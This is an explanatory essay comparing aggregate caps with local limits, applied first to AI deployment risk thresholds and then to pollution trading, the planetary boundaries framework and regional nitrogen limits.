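# Global and Local Limits in the Oversight of AI Deployment

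## When one total can stand in for many local limits

Governments and companies often control a harmful activity by setting a limit on one measurable quantity connected with it. The limit can apply to the activity as a whole, as when a country caps its yearly emissions of a pollutant, or place by place, as when a city sets a maximum concentration of a pollutant in its air. Rules on artificial intelligence (AI) mostly rely on measures that don't vary by place, such as the amount of computation used to train a model or the model's score on a test of dangerous abilities. Yet many harms of AI depend on where people use a system. A chatbot that works safely in one clinic may do damage in another where patients speak a language it handles badly.

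Environmental economists have studied whether one total limit can protect people in different places since the early 1970s, because two identical power stations can do very different damage depending on the wind and on who lives nearby. They concluded that one total sometimes works perfectly, and they can state when it does.

### Boundaries, caps and triggers

The control variable is the quantity that people measure and limit because they think it drives the harm or at least tracks it. For example, a lake that receives phosphorus from farms may turn abruptly from clear to murky above some yearly load. That load is a tipping point, and it exists whether or not anyone has set a limit there. If biologists can only place it between 40 and 70 units a year, that range is the zone of uncertainty. The boundary is the limit people then choose, and a cautious authority would set it at 40 or lower.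 Many harms have no tipping point and just grow with the load, so people set the boundary by deciding how much harm to accept.

A local limit applies to one place, population or use and is based on what it can bear. An aggregate limit caps the total across many places, sources or uses. A hot spot is a place where harm concentrates even though the total stays within the aggregate limit.

Discussions of AI thresholds tend to confuse aggregate limits with uniform triggers and society-wide boundaries. A uniform trigger is a number that is the same everywhere and applies to each model or company separately. Crossing it starts duties, such as testing or tighter security, but it does not cap any total. A society-wide boundary is a limit on some condition of a whole society, such as the share of its hospitals that depend on a single AI model. It reflects a judgement about what is acceptable but does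 not determine who must cut back when the limit is exceeded, so an authority that wanted to enforce it would still need a cap or some other instrument.

A risk limit for each nuclear reactor doesn't cap the total risk, which grows with the number of reactors. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan report that American regulators require operators to keep the risk of core damage below one in 10,000 per reactor-year. A country with 100 reactors at that limit should expect one such accident a century. With 1,000 reactors, it should expect one a decade, even if every operator complies.

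Most AI thresholds in force apply to one model at a time. These include the European Union's rule for models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the unit developers use to count the arithmetic needed to train a model). They also include capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes capability thresholds as the most common approach in the safety frameworks of leading AI developers.

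As a result, nobody caps the sum of many deployments. Ten developers may each release a model just under the threshold. One developer may supply a single model to a thousand businesses or to a million, and its reach (the number of users, businesses or applications that depend on it) is not counted. Leaving the total uncapped is defensible where one model could cause the whole harm by itself, for example by helping someone make a weapon, but much less so where harm builds up across many ordinary uses.

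The way companies measure risk widens the gap. Many assess marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to a baseline, which is often a model already on the market. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that shifting baselines may let absolute risk rise undetected across the industry. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that if a company does count the systems it expects from competitors, it may use their recklessness to excuse its own.

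### The arithmetic of many sources and many places

A short formula shows when a total is enough. Number the sources of harm i and the places that suffer it j. Let xᵢ be the load from source i, whether tonnes of smoke or hours of use. Let aᵢⱼ be the harm that one unit of load from source i does at place j, and let tⱼ be the most that place j can bear. Every place is safe if

Σᵢ aᵢⱼ xᵢ ≤ tⱼ for every place j.

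Checking the local limits means adding up what all the sources do to one place, comparing the sum with that place's own limit, and repeating this for each place. The formal treatment goes back to *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs* (Montgomery, 1972). *On Marketable Air-Pollution Permits* (Krupnick, Oates and Van de Verg, 1983) describes the air-pollution case, where the places are "receptor points" on a map of concentrations and the coefficients come from a model of how smoke disperses. It notes that the limits may differ by place, so an authority could demand cleaner air in densely populated areas.

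Now suppose that every aᵢⱼ equals the same number a. The sum at every place becomes a times the total load, and the condition shrinks to

total load ≤ (smallest tⱼ) / a.

A harm is uniformly mixed when it depends only on the total load, not on where the load originates. Carbon dioxide, which mixes through the whole atmosphere, is the usual example. If each unit of load does half a unit of harm everywhere, and the most fragile place can bear 10 units of harm, the cap on the total load is 20 units.

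A single total can replace local limits even if one place can bear a load of 10 and another can bear 60. This doesn't waste the sturdier place's capacity, because any further load released anywhere would also reach the fragile place. The same load may also harm some places more than others, but a single total fails if the harm depends on where the load was released.

In the opposite case, each unit of load causes one unit of harm, and only at the site where it falls. Three sites can bear loads of 10, 30 and 60, so an authority caps the total load at 100. The loads then arrive as follows.

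| Site | Can bear | Load | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | four times its limit |
| B | 30 | 30 | exactly at its limit |
| C | 60 | 30 | half its capacity unused |
| Total | 100 | 100 | meets the cap |

Site A is a hot spot even though everyone has obeyed the cap. If loads may fall anywhere, the authority must allow for all of them falling on A, so only a cap of 10 is always safe. That cap leaves 90 of the 100 units of capacity unused.

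The same reasoning applies to the cases in between. The largest total that is safe however the load is distributed equals the smallest value of tⱼ / aᵢⱼ over all pairs of source and place, because in the worst case the entire load comes from the source that does the most damage relative to a place's limit. The more unequal the coefficients, the lower this cap, and one very harmful pairing is enough to lower it for every source.

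An authority that knows something about where loads will fall can safely set a higher cap. A cap of 30 is safe if loads always divide equally among the three sites, and the full 100 is safe if they always divide in the ratio 1 to 3 to 6. A total can therefore stand in for local limits even when harm is not uniformly mixed, provided that something else constrains how the loads are distributed. *Tradeable Permits for Pollution Control when Emission Location Matters* (Tietenberg, 1995) describes two programmes that could ignore location for this kind of reason. When the United States phased lead out of petrol, pipelines blended the products of different refiners, which averaged out the differences between them. In Santiago, Chile, the authorities required such deep overall cuts in particulates that any local deviation due to trading was small by comparison.

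### The case for one number

A single number is easy to check. Tietenberg calls a target for aggregate emissions the easiest to model and run, with rules that an authority can readily explain. Such a target is also predictable for companies, which need to know their own emissions and the price of a permit, but not the air quality everywhere downwind.

A single total is also hard to escape by moving. A factory facing local limits may shift to a district with capacity to spare, but under one total it counts the same wherever it goes, unless it leaves the jurisdiction. Because a pure total ignores location, however, it gives a newcomer no reason to avoid the places that are already worst off, and Tietenberg criticises it for this.

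Economists have estimated the cost of ignoring location by simulating a region where the authority sets one total for emissions, low enough to meet the air-quality target at every receptor point, and comparing its cost with that of the cheapest plan that meets the same targets. In the studies Tietenberg collected, the single total cost between 1.07 times as much as the cheapest plan, for sulphates in Los Angeles, and 33.9 times as much, for nitrogen dioxide in Chicago. In the Chicago study, conventional rules imposed source by source would have cost less than half as much as the single total. Like the Los Angeles study, Hahn (1981) found that accounting for location saved very little, in an example that used separate markets for different receptor points.

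The penalties are large when a few big polluters cluster around the dirtiest spot, because the total must fall very far before that spot is clean, and distant factories make expensive cuts that hardly help it. The waste is smaller where sources are spread out. These estimates also understate the cost of a single total, because they assume the authority knows in advance exactly which total will just meet the limit at the worst-placed receptor. A real authority does not know this and would issue fewer permits as a safety margin, which raises the cost further.

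### The case for local limits

Local limits fit the conditions at each site, protecting site A at 10 and letting site C use its 60. They can also save considerable money. One study of the Four Corners region of the American Southwest, which Tietenberg reviews, estimated that treating the whole area as one zone would cost three to four times as much as having a separate zone for each airshed.

In return, they require somebody to know the coefficients, which in air pollution vary with the height of the chimney, the temperature of the gas and the weather. Somebody also needs the authority to refuse a load at one site that would be acceptable at another. Krupnick and colleagues explain that under the purest version of the scheme, the regulator has fairly little to do once it has the coefficients, but each polluter must hold a separate kind of permit for every receptor point its smoke affects.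 They expected firms to find this very cumbersome, so they proposed a compromise in which polluters trade ordinary emission permits and the regulator blocks only those trades that would breach a standard somewhere. Tietenberg, in a book chapter on the spatial dimension of emissions trading, observed that no operating air-pollution trading programme followed the pure version.

As a compromise between one total and many local limits, a regulator can divide a region into a few zones, but it must then decide how much each zone may emit. The simple rules that researchers tested for this, such as equal percentage cuts, all proved expensive. Small zones also did not reliably prevent hot spots, because two neighbouring factories in the same zone can pollute quite different places if their chimneys differ in height.

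Atkinson and Tietenberg (1982) pointed out that every receptor point may meet its local limit while total emissions in the region rise. This happened in a simulation for Baltimore that Tietenberg describes, in which the extra particulates blew out to sea, where there were no receptors. Local limits alone do not protect places that nobody monitors, which is a good reason to keep a total as well, even where a total is not enough by itself.

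### Carrying the model over to AI

For AI, the sources are deployments of a model, and the places are the hospitals, schools, language communities or towns that feel the effects. The coefficients probably differ. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) defines AI risk as expected harm, which is the severity of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. The probabilities depend on the setting as well as the model, so the same system can carry different risks for different groups of users. This argument rests on a definition rather than a measurement, but it is enough to show that a uniform coefficient should not be assumed without evidence.

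The AI version is harder than the original for two reasons. Air-quality regulators can use dispersion models to estimate their coefficients from physics, but AI regulators have no comparable model. They often lack even a list of sources, because there is no standard way to list which products depend on which models, as Ziosi and colleagues report.

The formula's other problem is that it adds up harms as if they were separate. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue that harms from AI may not stay separate. A small defect in a widely used model can appear in every application built on it, and a failure in one connected system can set off failures in others. A hundred sites could each be within limits that assume they fail independently, and still all fail on the same day. The formula is a poor guide to such chain reactions, though it remains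 useful for showing what a total leaves out.

### Four questions for each case

The environmental and AI cases differ too much for a single verdict on global limits, but the same four questions apply to each.

Measures differ in how closely they track harm. Training compute is easy to count but far removed from any injury. Even capability tests can be ambiguous. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that company thresholds often leave it unclear whether they refer to a model's raw ability or to what a particular kind of attacker could do with it.

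Those who set limits under uncertainty may place the boundary at the safe end of the zone of uncertainty, add a margin to the cap, or wait for better evidence. Kolt and colleagues favour acting on incomplete evidence where harm could spread quickly, because the damage from delay then multiplies, while the burden of early precautions tends to grow only by addition. This argument is much weaker where harm is slow and reversible.

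One cap on the total is sufficient if the harm depends only on the total. If the harm depends on where the load originates, whether one cap is sufficient depends on how unequal the coefficients are and whether anything keeps loads away from the weakest sites.

A local limit does little good unless the people who know local conditions have power over the source. A global limit also needs someone who can count the total. In nuclear safety, Behrens and Özcan write, international standards are general and often not legally binding, and national regulators set the actual requirements. The United States uses numerical limits, France uses more conservative ones, and Britain relies on case-by-case judgement. All operators within a country answer to the same regulator. At the time of the comparison, in late 2024, AI developers were mostly still setting their own thresholds.

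## How the planetary boundaries and their uncertainty zones were set

The planetary boundaries are limits on human pressures on the Earth as a whole, such as carbon dioxide in the air and forest clearing. A group of 29 scientists led by Johan Rockström of the Stockholm Resilience Centre proposed them in 2009. Governments and companies have since used them, and a proposal called Silicon Boundaries applies the idea to AI.

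Some of these boundaries concern harms that spread evenly across the planet, so a single global number makes sense. Others add up local damage to individual rivers or forests, and the usefulness of a global number for these has been disputed almost from the start.

### Choosing what to measure

*Planetary Boundaries* (Rockström, Steffen and colleagues, 2009) took as its baseline the Holocene, the roughly 10,000 years since the last ice age, when conditions were stable enough for people to develop agriculture and complex societies. The first major revision, *Planetary boundaries* (Steffen, Richardson and colleagues, 2015), defended this choice by calling the Holocene the only state of the planet known for certain to support present-day societies. This is an argument from caution, since it doesn't show that other states would fail to support them.

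The group then identified nine processes that keep the planet in this state: climate change, ocean acidification, ozone depletion, the nitrogen and phosphorus cycles (counted together), freshwater use, land conversion, biodiversity loss, fine particles in the air, and chemical pollution. For each process, they wanted the control variable that was, on balance, the most comprehensive, aggregated and measurable.

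The researchers who set the boundaries could not always find a good measure. For biodiversity, they wanted to measure how much living things regulate the planet. No such measure existed, so they used the extinction rate instead, but warned that losing some species, such as corals or top predators, does disproportionate damage. They proposed no number for particles or chemicals. Industry sells some 80,000 to 100,000 chemicals, and scientists know almost nothing about their combined effects.

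Tipping points are hard to locate because scientists may not understand the mechanism, other processes may feed back on the control variable, and nobody knows how long a system can stay past a critical level before it changes. Rockström and colleagues estimated a zone of uncertainty for each of the seven processes they could quantify and set each boundary at the cautious end of its zone. They had some confidence in only three of the seven boundaries and called some of the others best guesses.

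The group also set each boundary on the assumption that humanity was respecting all the others, yet in 2009 it estimated that people had already crossed three: climate change, biodiversity loss and interference with the nitrogen cycle. The group expected many of the interactions between boundaries to shrink the safe space, so by its own reasoning some of the limits were probably too generous.

### The climate boundary step by step

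The climate boundary has two control variables. The first is the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, measured in parts per million (ppm). Carbon dioxide matters most because people emit so much of it and it stays in the air for so long. The second is radiative forcing, the change since pre-industrial times in the balance between the energy that reaches the Earth and the energy that leaves it, measured in watts per square metre. Forcing is the more complete measure because it also includes the effects of other greenhouse gases and of particles that cool the planet by reflecting sunlight.

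Governments were already converging on a different limit, warming of no more than 2°C. Rockström and colleagues described that target as a mixture of science, value judgements and political realism. They wanted a limit based on physical tipping points, and reached 350 ppm in three steps.

The reasoning behind the climate boundary began with how strongly temperature responds to carbon dioxide. Standard models predicted about 3°C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide, but they counted only fast effects, such as changes in clouds and sea ice. Including slow effects, such as shrinking ice sheets and shifting vegetation, raised the estimate to about 6°C, with a range of 4 to 8°C. A given concentration might therefore do far more damage in the long run than the standard models suggested.

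The carbon dioxide boundary came from the geological record. Over the past 65 million years, the planet was largely free of ice until carbon dioxide fell to about 450 ppm, give or take 100. This suggests that the large polar ice sheets could begin to disappear for good if carbon dioxide rises to somewhere between 350 and 550 ppm. The inference is uncertain because ice sheets may not melt at the same concentration at which they formed, as the group acknowledged.

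Finally, they checked the range against what was already happening. At 387 ppm, the level at the time, summer sea ice in the Arctic was retreating fast, and Greenland and West Antarctica were losing ice. The bottom of the range did not look overcautious, so they set the boundary there.

The upper end of the zone, 550 ppm, is not a second limit, and the ice sheets might not survive up to that level. Steffen and colleagues explain that, in general, a critical change is very unlikely below the zone and much more likely above it. In 2015 they lowered the upper end to 450 ppm, citing accumulated evidence. They also listed changes, such as more intense heatwaves and faster ice loss, that they thought confirmed both the boundary and the narrower zone. The heatwaves show that harm is growing, but they are weak evidence of where a tipping point lies, and the ice loss is more direct evidence.

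| Control variable | Boundary | Zone in 2009 | Level reported in 2009 | Zone in 2015 | Level reported in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide (ppm) | 350 | 350–550 | 387 | 350–450 | 399 |
| Radiative forcing (watts per square metre) | 1.0 | 1.0–1.5 | 1.6 | 1.0–1.5 | 2.3 |

The carbon dioxide concentration rose by only 12 ppm between the two papers, but it moved from about a fifth of the way through the zone of uncertainty to almost halfway, mostly because the zone had shrunk. The choice of control variable matters even more. In the 2015 figures, the climate was inside the zone if measured by carbon dioxide and well past it if measured by forcing, although the estimate of forcing was rough (1.1 to 3.3). The 2015 paper's summary chart used carbon dioxide and so showed the milder result.

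### A limit with no known global tipping point

Rockström and colleagues proposed that crops should cover no more than 15% of the planet's ice-free land, with a zone of uncertainty from 15 to 20%. Farmers were then cultivating about 12%. In their summary, the group judged a global tipping point unlikely and regional ones likely, so they had no equivalent of the ice record from which to derive the 15%.

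The location of the fields matters at least as much as their total area. Farmers can return to abandoned cropland in eastern Europe without clearing forest, but a little more clearing in the Amazon might turn the whole basin into dry savanna. The group therefore recommended keeping crops to the most productive land and leaving valuable forests and carbon-rich soils alone, although the 15% limit itself doesn't require this.

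In 2015, Steffen and colleagues changed the measure for the land boundary from cropland to forest cover, because forests have a stronger influence on climate. They asked for 85% of the potential forest to remain in the tropics and the far north, but only 50% in temperate regions, where clearing has less effect on the global climate. They thus accepted that the coefficients in the earlier formula differ between regions. Their global limit of 75% is a weighted average of the three regional figures. The world could meet it even if too little tropical forest remained, as long as temperate countries kept more than 50% of theirs.

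### What the evidence settles and what people must decide

The evidence helps establish whether a tipping point exists and how wide the uncertainty zone around it is, but it doesn't determine where in the zone to set the limit. Suppose, for illustration, that the climate tipping point is equally likely to lie anywhere in the zone. Holding carbon dioxide at 370 ppm would then carry a 10% chance of crossing the tipping point with the 2009 zone and a 20% chance with the 2015 zone. Neither figure determines whether the risk is worth taking in return for a slower reduction in fossil fuels.

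The same example shows why the boundary stayed at 350 ppm when the top of the zone fell by 100 ppm. A limit at the safe end carries no risk under either zone, but anyone who accepted a 10% risk would have had to lower their limit from 370 to 360 ppm.

Setting a boundary takes judgement even where scientists know the critical value exactly. Corals and many molluscs build their skeletons and shells from a mineral called aragonite, which dissolves in seawater once a measure called its saturation state falls below 1. The pre-industrial average for surface water was 3.44. Rockström and colleagues set the boundary at 80% of that, or about 2.75, a number they called subjective. They chose it because some organisms suffer well before their shells dissolve and because polar waters will reach 1 long before the average does.

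Setting the boundaries also required deciding whom to protect. The ozone hole over Antarctica is a textbook tipping point, but the ozone boundary is based on the layer outside the polar regions because thinning there would harm far more people, even though that layer has no clear tipping point.

Rockström and colleagues acknowledged that choosing a safe distance involves "normative judgments" about risk. Biermann and Kim (2020), in *The Boundaries of the Planetary Boundary Framework*, reply that this admission had no effect on how the group worked. Almost all its members were natural scientists, and they didn't systematically consult governments or the public. If experts present a limit as a fact of nature, politicians can only enforce it, whereas they could weigh a target against other needs. Biermann and Kim think this difference matters little for ozone, where hardly anyone disputed the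 goal, but a great deal for water and land, where basic human needs are at stake.

Pickering and Persson, cited in the same review, defend the framework by arguing that scientists could propose boundaries and then negotiate targets with citizens and governments in repeated rounds. The 2009 group didn't set its boundaries that way, though it would be a reasonable division of labour.

### From three crossed boundaries to seven

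The number of crossed boundaries has risen with almost every assessment. Steffen and colleagues counted four in 2015, adding land to the original three. Richardson, Steffen and colleagues (2023) counted six in *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries*, the first study to quantify all nine, according to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Planetary Boundaries*. In 2025 the Planetary Health Check, a yearly report that uses the framework, added ocean acidification as the seventh. Only the ozone layer and fine particles remained within their global limits.

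The number of crossed boundaries is a poor measure of how fast the planet is deteriorating. Land was inside its boundary in 2009, with 12% under crops against a limit of 15%. By 2015 the scientists had changed the control variable to forest cover, which put land outside its boundary, with 62% of the original forest left against a required 75%. Synthetic chemicals and other "novel entities" could not count as a crossed boundary in 2015 because they had no numerical limit.

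Some of the deterioration is real. Richardson and colleagues found that the overshoot had grown for every boundary that earlier assessments listed as crossed. Following each control variable separately is a better way to track the trend than counting the total number of crossed boundaries.

### Do the global tipping points exist?

Nordhaus and colleagues criticized the framework in *Planetary Boundaries*, a 2012 review from the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research group in California. They accepted that the climate has global tipping points and that ocean acidification, ozone and phosphorus have something comparable, though the phosphorus threshold is extremely far off. They found no such thresholds for the other six processes: land use, biodiversity, nitrogen, fresh water, airborne particles and chemical pollution.

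They argued that without a tipping point, damage increases as a limit is loosened, and no particular number stands out as the place to set it. These processes also act locally, so using less water in one river basin does nothing for a dry basin elsewhere, and using less fertiliser in Africa, where many farmers need more, would not clean up regions that use too much. When such processes do affect the whole planet, they do so mostly through the climate. On this view, limits on them are a means of protecting the climate and not boundaries in their own right.

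The review also rejected the Holocene baseline for everything except climate. Today's population depends on irrigation and synthetic fertiliser, both of which push the planet away from Holocene conditions. This objection is strong, since a stable climate doesn't show that the amount of nitrogen in Holocene soils was best for people.

The review is less fair about what the 2009 group claimed. It criticised the idea that planetary boundaries exist regardless of people's preferences, but Rockström and colleagues had written this about tipping points and described boundaries as values that people choose. Still, they wrote in the same passage that the boundaries respect the Earth's "rules of the game", which made the misreading easier.

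Biermann and Kim discuss a related concern that Simon Lewis raised in *Nature* in 2012: treating local problems as global may "spread political will thinly". For example, a campaign for a global water limit could use up effort that would achieve more in a river basin or in climate negotiations.

The framework's defenders reply that a boundary doesn't need a global tipping point, for two reasons. Local changes can add up to a global concern if enough lakes turn murky or enough forests die. They can also weaken the planet's resilience, its capacity to absorb shocks without leaving its present state. Damaged forests and soils, for example, may take up less carbon, which would push the climate closer to the point at which Greenland loses its ice.

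The first reason justifies keeping a global tally, since a thousand ruined lakes are a large loss. But it doesn't justify a global cap, because a world cap on phosphorus would still allow high concentrations around the most fragile waters.

The second reason is better because it rests on a physical link between places, and forests provide the clearest case. Rockström and colleagues describe a simulation in which clearing the northern Amazon shifted the jet stream and altered temperature and rainfall as far away as Tibet. But the simulated clearing was extreme, and the effect occurred through the climate, as Nordhaus and colleagues would expect. It remains unknown whether local tipping points can set off a global one. Steffen and colleagues called this an interesting research question in 2015, and Biermann and Kim still found no answer in 2020.

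Steffen and colleagues also added regional limits. They kept global limits for water, land and nutrients but added others for river basins, forest types and farmland. For airborne particles they set only a regional limit, for South Asia, based on how much sunlight the haze blocks. On the scale they used, the natural background there is about 0.15, and the monsoon would probably weaken substantially at around 0.50. They set the boundary at 0.25, and the actual level was about 0.30. Like the climate boundary, this limit is set some margin below a suspected tipping point, but it applies only to the region where the harm would occur.

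The reply therefore partly succeeds. It shows that limits can be worthwhile without a global tipping point, and it makes a good case for a global limit on forest loss if the limit distinguishes between kinds of forest. It does not show that one world total is the right control for water or nutrients. Adding regional limits to the framework conceded much of what its critics had said about scale.

### Building a global boundary from local ones

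A newer proposal starts from local limits. In *An Empirically Grounded Data-Driven Methodology for Setting Planetary Boundaries thresholds*, Ben Uri, Stenzel and colleagues (2025) divide the world's land into grid cells. For each cell they need a yes-or-no record of whether the ecosystem is degraded and a measure of pressure, for which they use the share of natural plant growth that people harvest or prevent (human appropriation of net primary production, or HANPP).

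They then look for the level of pressure that best separates degraded cells from healthy ones. Any cut-off produces false alarms, which are healthy cells above it, and missed cases, which are degraded cells below it. Raising the cut-off reduces false alarms but increases missed cases. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting, for every possible cut-off, the share of degraded cells caught against the share of healthy cells wrongly flagged.

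Take an invented region with 40 degraded cells and 60 healthy ones.

| Cut-off (share of plant growth taken) | Degraded cells caught | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36 | 4 | 18 |
| 30% | 28 | 12 | 6 |

The 30% cut-off makes fewer mistakes overall than the 20% cut-off (18 versus 22), but 20% is the better choice if a missed case is more than one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. A ROC curve shows how often each cut-off makes each kind of mistake, but people still have to decide how much each kind matters, which is a more precise form of the question of what risk is acceptable.

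Ben Uri and colleagues repeat the exercise with several indicators of degradation and use the median of the resulting cut-offs as the local limit. They then add up the cells that exceed this limit to derive a global boundary. Using the median is less cautious than the 2009 method, because half of the cut-offs are at or below it. Always choosing the safe end would mean using the lowest cut-off.

The method is useful for comparing control variables. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen degraded cell is under more pressure than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the pressure level separates the two groups perfectly. The 2009 group had to pick its control variables by expert judgement, and this score would show whether another measure tracks damage better.

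The result depends on how independent the records of damage are. A related paper, *Mapping functional biosphere integrity via human appropriated NPP and ecosystem change* (Stenzel, Priesner and colleagues, 2026), used ten indicators to identify where local limits had already been exceeded. One was the human footprint index, which maps pressures such as farmland and roads. Both this index and HANPP measure human activity, which partly explains any agreement between them, so that agreement is weak evidence about when ecosystems break down.

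Adding up cells also doesn't show how many of them the planet can safely lose. Stenzel, Ben Uri and colleagues (2025) found in *Breaching planetary boundaries* that 60% of the world's land had exceeded its local limit and 38% was already at high risk of degradation. They left finding a planetary threshold to further research. Their map shows which places are under the most strain, which a world average cannot do, but the global limit has to be set another way.

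### Why a global boundary does not divide into local shares

Governments and companies that adopt the framework usually want to know their own share of the global limits. Steffen and colleagues warned that they had not designed the framework to be divided among nations or communities. It does not account for who caused the damage or who benefited, and the processes it covers affect one another across borders.

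An equal share per person also doesn't reflect what each place can sustain. A country in a wet climate could exceed its share of the world's water without harming any river, while a dry country could drain its only river without exceeding its share. Carbon dioxide, by contrast, mixes evenly through the atmosphere, so any division that stays within the total protects the climate equally well, and the remaining dispute is about fairness. For forests, location and fairness are both problems. A global minimum for forest cover most burdens the countries that still have forests, while much of Europe cleared its own centuries ago.

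Biermann and Kim review several attempts to divide the planetary boundaries among countries and regions. Nilsson and Persson considered a share for the European Union and concluded that the approach was neither feasible nor desirable. They preferred to tackle the main activities in the region that cause the damage. Dao and colleagues calculated limits for Switzerland, assuming that everyone has equal environmental rights. They found that about half of the environmental impact of Swiss consumption occurs abroad, so a limit that covered only Swiss territory would reward the country for moving its damage elsewhere. Teah and colleagues drew up limits for a dry region of western China, leaving out climate change because no region can manage it alone. Local officials welcomed the work but did not build it into policy.

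## Nitrogen and fresh water under a global limit

Nitrogen and fresh water are the planetary boundaries for which researchers have tried hardest to connect a world total with damage in particular places. For nitrogen, they calculated a limit for each small area of farmland and added the limits up. For water, they started with a world total and now count the areas where conditions differ from those of the past. Both methods capture local damage much better than a simple total, but neither produces a world number that would be safe to apply to a single river or farming district.

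### Why the same surplus does different damage

Crops take up only part of the nitrogen that reaches a field, and the rest is the surplus. In 2010 the world's farmland received 233 million tonnes of nitrogen from fertiliser, manure, nitrogen-fixing crops and the air, according to *Identifying the safe operating space for food systems*. The surplus was 119 million tonnes, about half of the total.

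Some of the surplus nitrogen escapes as ammonia and settles on land nearby, where a few plants thrive on it and crowd out the others. Some runs off into rivers and lakes and feeds algae, whose decay uses up the oxygen in the water. Some seeps as nitrate into groundwater that people may drink.

A wet region can dilute more nitrogen than a dry one. If the limit is 5 milligrams of nitrogen per litre of runoff, a hectare with 500 millimetres of runoff a year can lose 25 kilograms of nitrogen, while one with 100 millimetres can lose only 5. Ecosystems also differ in how much nitrogen they tolerate, and a river that already receives a city's sewage can take less nitrogen from farms.

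Microbes turn some nitrogen pollution into nitrous oxide, a long-lived greenhouse gas that also damages the ozone layer. Because this gas mixes evenly through the atmosphere, a single global limit would suit it well. But most of the damage that nitrogen does to water and wildlife is local.

### How the nitrogen model works

Schulte-Uebbing, Beusen and colleagues (2022), in *From planetary to regional boundaries for agricultural nitrogen pollution*, estimated how much nitrogen farms in each part of the world could use without exceeding local thresholds. They divided the land into grid cells of half a degree, about 55 kilometres across at the equator. The supplement to the preprint, *From planetary to regional nitrogen boundaries for targeted policy support*, gives three thresholds:

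- For land ecosystems, the nitrogen settling from the air may not exceed a yearly amount that depends on the vegetation. It is 7.5 kilograms per hectare in boreal forest, 12.5 in temperate forest and 20 in tropical forest.
- For surface water, the limit is 2.5 milligrams of nitrogen per litre. The researchers allowed 5 milligrams in the runoff, because they estimated that about half the nitrogen drops out along the way.
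- For groundwater, the water seeping down from farmland may contain 11.6 milligrams of nitrate nitrogen per litre, based on a drinking-water standard.

For each threshold, the researchers calculated how much farm nitrogen could be allowed. They started with the permitted pollution and subtracted the nitrogen from other sources, such as sewage, which they assumed would stay constant. They then divided the remainder by the share of farm nitrogen that ends up as that type of pollution.

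This example uses an invented area of 100 hectares, half farmland and half temperate forest, with 200 millimetres of runoff a year. Nitrogen amounts are in kilograms a year.

| Threshold | Total allowed | From other sources | Left for farms | Share of farm nitrogen taking this route | Permitted farm nitrogen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land ecosystems | 1,250 | 250 | 1,000 | 10% | 10,000 |
| Surface water | 1,000 | 300 | 700 | 10% | 7,000 |
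| Groundwater | 580 | 0 | 580 | 5% | 11,600 |

The lowest figure in the last column sets the limit, so farmers in this area may use 7,000 kilograms. If their crops take up half, the permitted surplus is 3,500 kilograms. The real equations are longer, partly because some of the nitrogen in groundwater later reaches rivers.

With a quarter of the runoff, the area's streams could take only 250 kilograms of nitrogen in total. Sewage and other sources would already exceed that, so farmers could not meet the threshold even if they stopped using fertiliser. Schulte-Uebbing and colleagues therefore call for cuts in nitrogen from sewage as well as more efficient farming.

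To simplify the calculation, the researchers assume that the nitrogen a cell releases into the air settles in the same cell. They also use each cell's runoff as a stand-in for its river, although the river also carries nitrogen from farms upstream. To check the second simplification, they compared the two measures. 51% of farmland was in cells where the runoff was over its limit and 48% was in cells where the river was over its limit, in almost the same places.

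In the formula for many sources and many places, these simplifications set the harm that one cell does to another to zero. That is reasonable for a world map, but the map cannot show which upstream farmers should cut back to protect a particular lake.

### A world total that depends on who uses it

If no area increases its surplus, the permitted surpluses add up to 43 megatonnes a year, 64% less than the actual surplus of 119 megatonnes in 2010. If farmers in areas below their limits may use more nitrogen until their crops reach their potential yields, the total rises to 57 megatonnes.

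Either total is safe only if the surplus is distributed as in the model. The regional figures show how much this distribution matters. They cover all the nitrogen that farmland receives, not just the surplus, and the permitted amounts include increases in areas with room for more. The last column shows the result if every region instead made the same 42% cut, which would meet the same world total.

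| Region | Nitrogen in 2010 (kg per hectare) | Permitted | After an equal 42% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Africa, excluding South Africa | 27 | 56 | 16 |
| Western Africa | 39 | 69 | 23 |
| Brazil | 89 | 131 | 52 |
| United States | 95 | 41 | 55 |
| Western Europe | 141 | 61 | 82 |
| India | 161 | 45 | 93 |
| China region | 152 | 31 | 88 |
| World | 100 | 58 | 58 |

After the equal cut, farms in the China region would still use almost three times as much nitrogen as the local environment can bear. West African farmers, many of whom need more nitrogen to raise their yields, would be limited to a third of what their land could safely take. Central America, Southeast Asia and Indonesia also have room for some more nitrogen.

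Meeting the groundwater threshold alone would allow the world to use 5% more nitrogen than in 2010, if farmers used it in the right places. Meeting only the threshold for land ecosystems would require using 5% less, and meeting only the one for surface water would require 15% less. Meeting all three would require 42% less, because different thresholds set the limit in different cells. A government that checked the three world totals separately would therefore greatly underestimate the reduction needed.

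Each region's room for growth depends partly on how people farm now. Where the environment could bear more nitrogen than crops can use, Schulte-Uebbing and colleagues capped the allowance at the amount needed for potential yields at farmers' current efficiency. Environmental thresholds don't constrain about 75% of Japan's farmland, so it receives a large allowance partly because its farmers waste a lot of nitrogen. The researchers considered using the best available farming methods as the standard instead, but this would have required a separate study of what is achievable in each region.

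### How reliable the nitrogen limits are

The results depend heavily on the thresholds. Published limits for healthy surface water range from 0.5 to 4 milligrams per litre, and some waters tolerate more than others. The limits for land ecosystems are averages for broad types of vegetation, so they are too loose for the most sensitive places. Most of the evidence comes from Europe and the United States. The nitrate threshold for groundwater applies even where nobody drinks the water, but it may seriously understate the danger to people who do.

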